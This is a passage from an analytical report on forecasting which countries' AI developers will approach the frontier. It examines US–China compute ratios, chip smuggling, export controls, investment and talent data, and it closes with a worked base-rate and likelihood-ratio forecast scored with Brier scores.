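The table uses g = 2.6 and three illustrative values of a. The second column uses the national ratio. The third uses an estimate from Parrack (2026), *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, that one leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart.

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Lag if R = 7.2 (countries) | Lag if R = 3.5 (developers) |
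|---|---|---|
| None | 25 months | 16 months |
| 2 times | 14 months | 9 months |
| 3 times | 12 months | 7 months |

The measured lag has averaged about seven months. With the national ratio, training methods would have to become about 11 times more efficient each year to produce a lag that short. The developer ratio fits much better. It is also more sensible to use, because American compute is divided among several rival developers and their customers. But the exact match at a threefold gain is weak support for the formula, because that gain was assumed.

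The formula also assumes that both countries learn about better methods at the same time. If the follower learns about them d years late, the lag becomes

lag = (ln R + d × ln a) / (ln g + ln a).

With R = 3.5, a threefold yearly gain and a six-month delay, China's lag rises from 7 months to between 10 and 11. American companies may therefore lengthen the lag when they stop publishing their methods, even if they buy no more chips.

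Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold compute advantage makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, because experiments can run in parallel only up to a point. If Chinese developers had worked at that disadvantage for a year without copying anything, they would have fallen almost six months further behind. The lags measured between early 2025 and mid-2026 show no such growth. Either compute had a smaller effect on research speed then, or Chinese developers made up the difference by learning from American models.

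### Chips by country

Sources disagree about the ratio R because they count different things. Epoch AI relies on customs records for its national shares. 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that this works because manufacturers package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so the chips cross a border on their way to a data centre. 何 also reports that China received about 18% of the chips but only 10% of the computing power, because it relies on weaker chips, so counting chips instead of computing power would nearly double its share.

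| Measure | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute received | since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| Compute received | first half of 2026 | 78% | |
| Advanced computing clusters, by location | 2025 | about 75% | 14% |
| Compute owned | end of 2025 | over 70% (five companies) | just over 5% |
| Private AI investment | 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |

The ownership figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). They count legal purchases by Chinese companies and leave out smuggled chips and computing power that the companies rent abroad. With those figures, R is at least 14 and the formula gives a lag of 33 months.

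Smuggling closes part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many Nvidia H100 chips) had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One estimate, based on indictments and press investigations of chips that left legal supply chains, has a median of about 530,000. Another, based on the number of Chinese resellers and how much each one sells, has a median of about 700,000. Both depend on guesses about how much smuggling goes unnoticed.

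Trade statistics support the claim that chip smuggling to China is extensive. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's customs-based figures may already include some of these servers, which would help explain why China's share is 10% in those figures and 5% by legal ownership.

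China's chip stock is too uncertain for the formula to predict its lag reliably. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories at the end of 2025. Smuggled chips bring the total to between 1.5 million and 2.8 million. The predicted lag is eight months shorter at the top of that range than at the bottom, and that difference is larger than the measured lag.

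Chinese companies also rent computing power in other countries, which US rules generally allow. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about half of the computing power that was probably inside China at the end of 2025, but counts of Chinese imports, clusters or purchases don't include it.

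Counts of data centres have gaps as well. The Federal Reserve (2026) counts Chinese systems only if they have been verified and advises treating its Chinese totals as lower bounds. Epoch AI's database of sites covers about 44% of the world's AI compute, according to its *AI data centers*.

### What satellite images showed at Horinger

Epoch AI's study of one large Chinese site avoids some of these problems because it starts from the buildings. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, to count and measure the cooling units on each building, since a building can run only as many chips as it can cool. They excluded one of the three zones because it had so little cooling. In the other two, they found four nearly identical finished buildings with room for 286 megawatts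 of computing equipment.

To check whether the buildings were in use, Cottier and Bye looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and for coloured blurs on the fans, which appear when the blades move between exposures. Three buildings were running. Based on which Huawei chips were available when each one opened, they estimated that the site had about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. A 910C does about 76% of the work of an H100. They therefore put the site's total at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000.

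Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, and Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match it. But Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a factor of 14 corresponds to 27 months, or between 21 and 35 given the uncertainty about Horinger. In November 2026, Horinger had about as much computing power as the world's largest site had in August 2024, when Colossus 1 opened.

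Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also shows how long such a site takes to build. Workers began clearing land in October 2023, and the first building opened 20 months later, in June 2025. The second followed by May 2026 and the third by August 2026. Epoch AI expects the fourth to open in December 2026 and another in early 2028. It forecasts that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in 2028, while Colossus 2 had already passed a million.

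Horinger illustrates why electricity is a poor proxy for computing power. Its four buildings could use 286 megawatts, but Epoch AI reduces this to 216 because about a quarter of the racks in the area are empty. Epoch AI also projects that the site's power will double by 2028 while its computing power rises by only 74%. China generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States, so its electricity supply is a poor guide to how many good chips its developers can get. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as the leader in energy, the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in chips and cloud computing, and the two sides as level in AI models.

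Even the figure of 81,000 may overstate Horinger's usable computing power, because H100-equivalents measure a chip's theoretical performance. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips when they can get them.

### Private investment

The investment gap is even wider than the compute gap. According to Stanford's figures, reported in The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. California alone received $218 billion.

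The ratio of American to Chinese investment has changed too fast to be a good guide to China's lag. Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* puts 2024 investment at $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, a ratio of about 12. The ratio roughly doubled to 23 in 2025, but the lag did not change nearly as much. Some of the 2025 money will pay for chips that have yet to train a model, so the effect may still come. In that case, the forecast should be a longer Chinese lag in 2027, and the headline that China closed the gap while spending 23 times less compares this year's models with money that had mostly not been spent when developers trained them.

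Stanford says that its figure for China probably understates Chinese spending, since the government invests through funds that don't appear in databases of private capital. The Council on Foreign Relations cites an estimate of $900 billion in Chinese government spending over ten years on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology. Nobody has published a reliable breakdown by field. If a third went to AI, that would be $30 billion a year, and adding this to the private total would reduce the ratio from 23 to under 7. The American total would also rise if it included government money, though probably by a smaller proportion.

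Private investment figures also leave out most of what established companies spend from their own income. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expect the largest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, more than twice private investment in 2025. Alibaba and Tencent likewise pay for data centres out of revenue. A total for startup investment would omit this spending in both the United States and China, and would omit a larger share in the country where big companies fund more of the work.

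Revenue may be a better measure because it shows who can keep paying. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. This is close to the ratio of Chinese to US computing power.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

A country's total computing power can be a poor guide to its AI capability because foreign companies may own the chips. The Carnegie paper gives the example of a data centre that Microsoft builds in Kenya, which remains largely foreign infrastructure. Kenya can tax and regulate the data centre but does not automatically control any models Microsoft trains there.

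The United Arab Emirates is the clearest case of a country that attracts data centres but had no developer near the frontier in August 2026. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy rank it with the United States as the best place to build a data centre, largely because the government can direct state-owned utilities to connect projects quickly. The large Stargate site in Abu Dhabi is a joint venture between the Emirati company G42, Microsoft and OpenAI. If OpenAI trains a model there, the model will count as American even though the chips count towards the Emirates' computing power.

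South Korea is the opposite case. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy list it, along with Australia and Italy, among the American allies with no major publicly known AI computing site in operation, but it came third in the 2025 count of notable models. Korean companies may use many smaller sites or rent computing power abroad, and notable models need not be close to the frontier. Still, a forecaster who ranked countries by their large data centres would have missed South Korea and picked the Emirates.

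Counting compute by owner is also a problem because, according to Epoch AI, most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, roughly 5 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had the highest scores on the ECI in August 2026, rent almost all of their compute. Google's best model that month scored slightly below Moonshot's Kimi K3, although Google owned well over twice as much compute as probably existed in all of China.

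This comparison is partly unfair to Google, which rents chips to other companies, including Anthropic, and uses many for its own products. The compute a developer uses for training and research is what should matter. The 2023 ranking by largest training run identified the three eventual leaders, but such a ranking is hard to repeat because developers are secretive. Forecasters therefore use national totals, which are easier to find but less relevant.

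### Why DeepSeek and Moonshot came so close

The formula with national compute puts China about two years behind, but Chinese developers were five to seven months behind. Even a well-informed observer would struggle to reconcile the two figures. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang says the United States has about seven times China's compute and a lead of six to nine months, without suggesting that these are in tension.

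Several explanations are plausible, and they have different implications for a forecast.

- **Concentration.** A follower needs enough compute for one good model, and the national ratio also counts the chips that serve American customers. If this is the main reason, the lag depends on how much compute the best-supplied Chinese developer has.
- **Better methods.** DeepSeek published techniques that cut the cost of training and running its models. If these gains were larger than those of American developers, they reduced R directly. A developer with 3.5 times less compute but twice the efficiency has an effective R of 1.75.
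- **Copying.** Chinese developers can train models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation. It lets a follower skip some of the expensive experiments, but it works only when there is a better model to learn from, so it would bring a country close to the frontier without taking it past.
- **Hidden compute.** Smuggled and rented chips do not appear in the totals. If they explain most of the difference, the formula is sound and the data are wrong.

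Hidden compute alone doesn't explain the difference between the predicted and observed lag. Even if China had 2.8 million H100-equivalents at home and another million abroad, the United States would still have had at least four times as much at the end of 2025, and the formula would give a lag of about 18 months. Concentration, methods or copying must explain the rest. A forecast based on compute therefore also depends on assumptions about these three factors, which nobody has measured well enough to quantify.

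Compute also fails as a leading indicator. The American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, and China's share of owned compute has fallen over time. Growth in the world's computing power has also slowed from a factor of 3.3 a year to 2.6, which lengthens the lag given by the formula. These trends implied a widening gap, but the gap had not widened by August 2026. The forecast that the lag would stay the same was more accurate. This conclusion could change, because the evidence covers one pair of countries over less than two years, and there had barely been time to train a model on the compute that arrived in early 2026.

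### Export controls

The US government can change China's supply of computing power faster than China can, so a forecast based on compute depends partly on American policy. The US restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it added a licence requirement for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to satisfy the earlier rules, so a forecast that extended the trend in H20 imports from March would have been wrong within weeks. The US lifted that restriction in July, but the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports, and Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of new AI compute in China.

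The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100, so the exports would raise China's end-of-2025 stock from the equivalent of about 1.9 million H100s to 4.9 million. Under the formula, that increase would shorten China's lag by about a year.

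Without imports, China would fall further behind. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Nvidia produces about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. Epoch AI expects the ratio to reach about 100 to 1 by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips, because Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and would get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. If China had to rely on Huawei alone, the formula would put its new compute about five years behind by 2028.

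Export controls also distort measures of investment and computing power. Chinese buyers paid almost $18 billion for H20 chips equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, or about $82,000 per H100-equivalent. In the largest alleged smuggling case, $2.5 billion of servers contained about 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about $18,000 each. Judged by spending, the H20 purchases would therefore be overrated more than fourfold relative to the smuggled servers, although the H20 is better at running models than these figures suggest. Controls also push some purchases into smuggling and foreign data centres, where they are harder to track, so a recorded fall in Chinese compute may partly reflect missing data.

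Recent US restrictions may test whether compute drives capability. Parekh (2026), in his newsletter *AI*, reports that the US government and American developers moved simultaneously in November 2026 against smuggled chips, rented foreign compute and distillation. He puts the American lead at nine months, up from three to six. If compute drives capability, the lead should keep growing through 2027 as Chinese developers exhaust the compute they have. But distillation has nothing to do with the number of chips, so a longer lead would not show which of the three measures caused it.

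### A five-factor comparison of two countries

Inkstick's *Why the US and China are Leading the AI Race* describes a paper by Amâncio Jorge de Oliveira, Janina Onuki and Rodrigo Pedrosa Lyra, published in a Brazilian journal of international relations, that tries to identify the causes of AI leadership. They scored the United States and China as having or lacking each of five conditions: a particular kind of regulation, government investment, a dynamic private sector, military integration, and dependence on foreign semiconductors. They then used qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding which combinations of conditions go with an outcome. They concluded that government investment and military integration were decisive, and that a dynamic private sector and access to chips were not.

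The method counts a condition as necessary if every successful case has it. The two successful cases are the United States and China, so anything they share would qualify, including nuclear weapons, a permanent seat on the UN Security Council and a population of more than 300 million. The method is more convincing when it rules conditions out. If the two countries truly differ on a condition, then countries can reach the frontier with or without it.

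But that depends on how the study scores dependence on foreign chips. It counts the United States as dependent, because companies in Taiwan and South Korea make its chips, and China as less dependent, because it has invested in its own manufacturers. One could as easily score China as dependent, because much of its computing power comes from Nvidia. Both countries would then count as dependent, and the same method would list dependence on foreign chips among the requirements for AI leadership.

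Two successes also cannot show that a condition is sufficient, because that requires checking whether any country had it and failed. Five yes-or-no conditions make 32 combinations, and the study covers two. The researchers acknowledge this limit and suggest adding the European Union, Japan and India. The United Arab Emirates would be a harder test of the finding on government investment, since it funded Falcon-180B but did not stay near the frontier.

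## Better early signals and a worked forecast

Papers, researchers, chips and money are inputs to frontier models. The models a country's developers have already released, and the people who built them, are closer to the outcome. A forecaster can also check both company by company, which helps when one or two companies determine a country's position.

### The record of a country's developers

A developer's last lag is easy to look up and hard to improve on as a forecast. In the backtest, forecasting each Chinese lag as equal to the previous one gave an average error of 1.8 months. For a smaller country, the record of past lags usually comes from a single company. The table uses Epoch AI's scores and covers every model since December 2023 that raised Mistral AI's best score by at least a point. It measures each lag from the first model anywhere that scored at least as high.

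| Mistral model | Released | ECI | First reached by | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | Dec 2023 | 118.0 | GPT-4, Mar 2023 | 9 months |
| Mistral Large | Feb 2024 | 120.9 | GPT-4, Mar 2023 | 11 months |
| Mistral Large 2 | Jul 2024 | 128.3 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 2 months |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | 134.9 | o1-preview, Sep 2024 | 8 months |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Apr 2026 | 142.5 | o1, Dec 2024 | 16 months |

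These lags are rough estimates. Mistral Large 2 was five months behind, counting from Google's announcement of Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024. Its score could be as low as 121.5, which would put it behind GPT-4, then 16 months old. The slowdown at the end is easier to trust because it is visible in the scores themselves. Mistral gained about eight points a year between July 2024 and April 2026, while the frontier gained 14. At those rates, Mistral falls about five months further behind each year.

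Mistral Large 4, launched on 6 October 2026, could have reversed this. Mistral says the trillion-parameter model is competitive with the strongest open models anywhere and well ahead of any open model from the United States or Europe. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that the company also claims to lead open models in agentic coding and cyber defence.

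Independent tests were less favorable to Mistral Large 4. It scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis index, the highest of any model from outside the United States and China but below open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek (Downing, 2026, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*). The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reports that it ranked 64th of 225 models, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna (*Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分*, 2026).

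Large 4 would need an ECI score above 150.0, which GPT-5 reached in August 2025, to have been less than 12 months behind at launch. That is 7.5 points more than Mistral Medium 3.5 scored six months before Large 4, and a gain of that size would be nearly twice Mistral's usual pace. The Artificial Analysis ranking isn't enough to tell whether Large 4 reached that score.

Its training run looks modest. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, gives 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, and 商傳媒 gives about two months. If each chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second (an assumption), the total was

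3,800 × 5.2 million seconds × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is about what Epoch AI estimates for Mistral Large 2 in 2024 and for GPT-4. Moonshot released its first model of a trillion parameters in July 2025, 15 months before Mistral did, and scaling01 puts Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion.

Whether the lag is growing or shrinking is harder to determine than its size, because the answer can depend on the index. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, matches each leading open model to the earliest closed model with the same Artificial Analysis score. By that measure, the lag fell from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the ECI, the lag grew between the same two models. DeepSeek V3 was level with o1-mini, which was three and a half months old, and V4 Pro was just below GPT-5, which was eight months old.

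Part of the disagreement arises because the V3 score on the ECI also covers an improved version from March 2025. But CAISI also put V4 Pro eight months behind, and it used some tests that no developer had seen. A forecaster who sees a falling lag should check whether it also falls on private tests.

Counting the teams that train competitive models shows how much a country depends on its best team. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes the frontier as a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts this with China, where companies as different as the phone maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan train competitive models. Gul argues that China therefore has no single point of failure. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) also emphasises the diversity of China's open-weight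 developers.

Gul's evidence for the newer companies is partly their share of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, where price matters as well as quality. The ECI supports his argument better. Of the seven Chinese models that first matched successive American levels on it between 2024 and 2026, Alibaba produced three, Moonshot two, and DeepSeek and Z.ai one each.

A simple way to measure this depth is to remove a country's best developer and recompute the lag. Without Moonshot, China's best score in mid-August 2026 would have been Alibaba's 156.4 instead of 157.3, and its lag would have been less than a month longer. Without Alibaba as well, China's best score would have been DeepSeek's 155.2, and its lag would have been about two months longer in total. Without Mistral, France would have had no recent score.

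A country with more teams also has more chances of reaching a given level of capability. If each of n teams independently has a probability p of reaching it, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 20%, four teams give a 59% chance. Chinese teams are far from independent, because they face the same chip restrictions and learn from one another's published methods, so the gain from having four is smaller than this.

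### The people on the author lists

Technical reports name the people who build models, and those lists are much shorter than lists of conference authors. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, examined the five main papers DeepSeek published between January 2024 and January 2025, which had 223 authors in total. They found 211 of these authors in OpenAlex in February 2025 and had career histories for 201.

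Of the 201 people, 111 (55%) had worked and trained only at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had held an American affiliation at some point, 31 of them for one year. A core group of 31 people appeared on all five papers.

Johnston and Zegart extended the study to seven papers in an update that the Hoover Institution published in June 2026. The number of authors had grown to 356. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had never held one outside China. The core group still had 31 members. The median number of citations per author had risen from 249 to 681.

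Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025) argues that DeepSeek's success should act as an "early-warning signal" about human capital. But Zegart and Johnston collected its data after DeepSeek's R1 model had shaken the stock market. The data's value for forecasting depends on how much of it an analyst could have found before January 2025.

| Finding | Could a forecaster have known it before January 2025? |
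|---|---|
| More than half of the authors had careers entirely in China | Yes, roughly. Three of the papers came out by June 2024 and a fourth in December |
| A stable core of 31 people | Almost. All 31 were among the 39 authors of the June 2024 paper on DeepSeek's coding model |
| The research team was growing | Yes. DeepSeek listed 105 research and engineering staff in May 2024 and 148 in December |
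| Median of 249 citations per author | Roughly |
| Median of 681 citations per author | No |
| 356 authors | No |

The rise in citations comes partly from DeepSeek's success, as the Hoover Institution update acknowledges, because every author of the R1 paper gets credit for all of its citations. The pool of authors also changed between the two studies, so the medians cover partly different people.

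The median citation counts available at the start of 2025 would not have made DeepSeek stand out. Zegart and Johnston compare DeepSeek's authors with the 265 people credited on OpenAI's o1 and stress that DeepSeek's core group had a higher median, 501 citations against 338. But 338 is the median for OpenAI's whole list, and the median for DeepSeek's whole list was lower, at 249.

The core group's record is less reliable than it looks. The update gives its earlier median as roughly 700, but the original study gives 501, so either the membership or the underlying data changed. Membership also depends heavily on the coding paper, because anyone not credited on it is excluded, even if they worked on every main model. Fifty people were on exactly four of the five papers.

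OpenAlex probably merges the records of some people who share a name. The American institutions it links to DeepSeek's authors include Boston Children's Hospital, the MD Anderson Cancer Center, Pfizer and a children's charity. The number of medical employers suggests that records of doctors and biologists have been mixed in, although some language-model engineers may have worked at such places. Merged records would make some authors with entirely Chinese careers appear to have American experience, so the true share of home-trained researchers may be well above 55%.

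The bigger weakness is the lack of a comparison group. Nobody seems to have published the same statistics for Chinese developers that fell behind, such as Baichuan and 01.AI, whose models appear in Epoch AI's data for 2023 and 2024 but have not set a Chinese record since. If their researchers had also spent their whole careers in China, the share of home-trained researchers could not have distinguished DeepSeek from them. A proper test would compute the same statistics for every Chinese developer that had published a technical report by June 2024 and check which statistics predicted the 2025 scores.

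DeepSeek's earlier models were a better early signal. DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, scored 125.5 on the scale that Epoch AI later computed, level with GPT-4 and a month ahead of Alibaba. DeepSeek V3, released a few weeks before R1, scored 136.5. An analyst who had tested these models would have expected another strong one without any information about who wrote the papers.

Author lists are more useful when people move, because a new company has no models to test. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, worked on Meta's Llama models before co-founding the company in 2023. His name was public on the Llama paper before Mistral had released anything, and within eight months Mistral had a model nine months behind the frontier. Yang Zhilin's return to China before he founded Moonshot gave a similar clue. Both examples are chosen in hindsight, and many other authors of important papers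 have founded companies that never came close to the frontier. Author lists will also become less useful if more developers stop publishing reports with full credits.

### Composite rankings and their weights

Some analysts combine many indicators into one national score instead of choosing among them. Stanford's Global Vibrancy Tool is the best-known example. Most such rankings normalise each indicator to a common scale, multiply it by a weight, and add up the results. A common way to normalise an indicator is

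z = (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest),

where x is the country's value and the lowest and highest values are those of the countries in the ranking. The score is then S = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …, with weights that add up to 1.

This example uses three indicators from earlier sections for India, South Korea and France: AI articles published from 2019 to 2024, notable models released in 2025, and growth in the annual number of AI articles. South Korea's article count is approximate.

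| | Articles | Notable models | Growth in articles | Score, equal weights | Score, weights 20/60/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 187,000 (z = 1) | 0 (z = 0) | 212% (z = 1) | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| South Korea | 47,000 (z = 0.04) | 5 (z = 1) | 87% (z = 0.38) | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| France | 40,000 (z = 0) | 1 (z = 0.2) | 11% (z = 0) | 0.07 | 0.12 |

India ranks first if the three indicators are weighted equally, and South Korea ranks first if notable models get 60% of the weight. The method has no rule for setting the weights, so neither choice is wrong. France is behind South Korea on all three indicators, so no choice of weights can put it ahead, although it is the only one of the three countries with a developer whose model has a recent ECI score.

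The ranking also depends on which countries are included. Suppose the analyst keeps the 20/60/20 weights and adds China, with about 450,000 articles, 30 notable models and 119% growth. South Korea's five models are now worth 0.17 instead of 1, because the top of the scale is now China's 30. South Korea's score drops to 0.18 and India's to 0.27, so India moves ahead again even though neither country's data has changed.

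Choosing the weights that would best have predicted past capability would still leave them largely arbitrary, because with 13 countries and two clear successes, many very different sets of weights would fit the past perfectly. Adding indicators also adds less information than it seems to. An index with separate entries for papers, citations and conference authors counts the size of a country's research system three times. A forecast that treats related indicators as separate pieces of evidence has the same problem, but there the forecaster can correct for it.

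### Writing a question that someone can settle

The worked example forecasts whether a developer from outside the United States and China will release a model within 12 months of the frontier by the end of 2028. The forecast needs exact resolution rules before anyone estimates a probability.

The question in State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* is reasonable but vague. The forecast is that a Chinese laboratory will overtake its American rivals on "a major leaderboard", such as Arena or Artificial Analysis. Elsewhere on the page, the standard is reaching first place, or holding it long enough to change perceptions. A model that led one leaderboard for a week could meet one standard but not the other. In October 2026, according to Benaich, Anthropic led on Artificial Analysis and Google led on Arena, so the strictest reading had not come true by then.

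A change to a leaderboard's tests can also make a forecast false. Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis published a new version of its index on 27 October, in which 60% of the tests are private or have secret answers. Mistral Large 4 fell from 38 to 25 points, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. The gap between the best closed model and the best model with published weights grew from 12 points to 26. A forecast that the best model with published weights would be within 15 points of the leader would therefore have become false without any new model being released. AI agents wrote the article and nobody reviewed it before publication, so the new figures need checking, though other outlets confirm the old score of 38.

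The rules for the example are therefore:

- **Window.** The developer must release the model to the public between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028. Mistral Large 4 came too early to count.
- **Measure.** The judge uses the ECI scores that Epoch AI publishes on 1 March 2029 and takes the central estimates.
- **Lag.** The lag runs from the first public release anywhere of a model that scored at least as high. It must be under 12 months.
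- **Nationality.** The developer's headquarters on the release date decide, and Google DeepMind counts as American.
- **Borrowed models.** A model that starts from the weights of an American or Chinese model does not count. Otherwise a small company could succeed by adjusting a copy of Kimi or Qwen.
- **Missing scores.** A model without an ECI score does not count.

The nationality rule affects the forecast more than any indicator does. If Google DeepMind counted as British, the answer would almost certainly be yes. The rule on missing scores lowers the probability a little, because South Korean developers had no scores by August 2026.

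### Starting from a base rate

The window is two years long, so the base rate (how often similar events have happened before) should come from earlier two-year periods. In 2023–24, Mistral released several models that were less than 12 months behind. In 2025–26, Mistral Medium 3 was eight months behind. That makes two successes in two periods.

Nobody should conclude from two cases that success is certain. Laplace's rule of succession handles short records by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

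base rate = (successes + 1) / (periods + 2) = 3 / 4 = 75%.

Counting models instead of periods gives nearly the same answer. Four of the five Mistral models in the first table were less than 12 months behind, which gives an estimate of (4 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 71%. The agreement is only mildly reassuring because both figures come from one company's releases.

### Updating with likelihood ratios

To update a forecast, it is easier to work with odds than with probabilities. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so 75% is odds of 3 to 1. Each new piece of evidence E has a likelihood ratio,

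LR = P(E, if the answer will be yes) / P(E, if the answer will be no),

and the new odds are the old odds multiplied by LR. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should change nothing.

The table applies this to three facts from late 2026. All its probabilities are assumed, and another forecaster could reasonably choose others.

| Evidence | Probability if yes (assumed) | Probability if no (assumed) | Likelihood ratio |
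|---|---|---|---|
| A. Mistral's latest model with an ECI score was 16 months behind | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| B. Outside tests put Mistral Large 4 behind several Chinese open models | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| C. Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 |

A long lag is a bad sign, but a country can recover from it. China's lag shrank from 14 months to four within a year, so the first probability is 0.30 rather than much lower. The funding round, which 商傳媒 reports valued Mistral at over €21 billion, makes a larger training run more likely. The round's ratio is small because the largest American companies spend far more and the United Arab Emirates fell behind despite having money.

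The table omits publication and talent indicators because the research rankings did no better than GDP at the 12-month threshold in the backtest. Their likelihood ratios would be close to 1, so leaving them out makes almost no difference to the forecast.

Multiplying everything gives odds of 3 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.9, or a probability of 47%. This is too low because A and B are largely the same evidence. Both come from one company with limited compute, and anyone who knew that Mistral was 16 months behind in April would have expected its next model to trail the Chinese ones in October.

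The correct calculation asks how much B adds once A is known:

LR(A and B) = LR(A) × P(B, given A, if yes) / P(B, given A, if no).

Suppose that, after a 16-month lag, the chance of another disappointing result is 0.60 if the answer will be yes and 0.85 if it will be no. These probabilities are also assumed. B's ratio is then 0.60 / 0.85 = 0.71 instead of 0.5.

| Treatment of A and B | Odds | Probability |
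|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.90 | 47% |
| Partly overlapping | 3 × 0.4 × 0.71 × 1.5 = 1.27 | 56% |
| B adds nothing | 3 × 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.80 | 64% |

The forecast is 56%, but it is much less precise than two digits suggest. Doubling one of the assumed ratios would raise the probability to 72%, and halving it would lower the probability to 39%. Extending Mistral's trend would give an even lower figure, because at eight points a year Mistral would be about two years behind by the end of 2028. But success by any developer in any other country would count, and a newcomer with experienced staff could appear within the two years, as Mistral did.

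Forecasters should also decide in advance which news would change their minds. The most useful news for this question would be an ECI score for Mistral Large 4. A score above 150.0 would mean that Mistral was within 12 months of the frontier in October 2026. If we assume that such a score is three times as likely if the answer will be yes as if it will be no, it would raise the odds from 1.27 to 3.8 and the probability to 79%.

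### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened. For one yes-or-no question it is

B = (p − o)²,

where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident mistake scores 1, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. For many questions, the score is the average. The rule rewards honesty, because a forecaster who believes the probability is 56% gets the best expected score by saying 56%.

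| Forecast | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|
| 75% (base rate alone) | 0.063 | 0.563 |
| 56% (after the three indicators) | 0.194 | 0.314 |
| 0% (Mistral's last lag persists and nobody else succeeds) | 1.000 | 0.000 |

We can't tell from one result whether the careful update was an improvement. The base rate will look better than the update if the answer turns out to be yes, and the persistence baseline will look best if it is no.

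It would take many results to show that. Suppose 56% is the true probability. The base-rate forecast then scores worse by an average of (0.75 − 0.56)² = 0.036 per question, but chance typically moves the difference on a single question by about 0.19 in either direction. For the average difference to be twice its standard error, a forecaster would need about (2 × 0.19 / 0.036)² ≈ 110 independent questions. Far fewer than 110 countries have a chance of reaching the frontier.

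A forecaster can get more information from the same event by giving probabilities for several thresholds at once. Suppose (again, all assumed) that the probability of a best lag under 6 months is 8%, under 12 months 56%, under 18 months 85% and under 24 months 95%. If the best model in the window turns out to be ten months behind, the four outcomes are no, yes, yes and yes, and the average Brier score is

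(0.08² + 0.44² + 0.15² + 0.05²) / 4 = 0.056.

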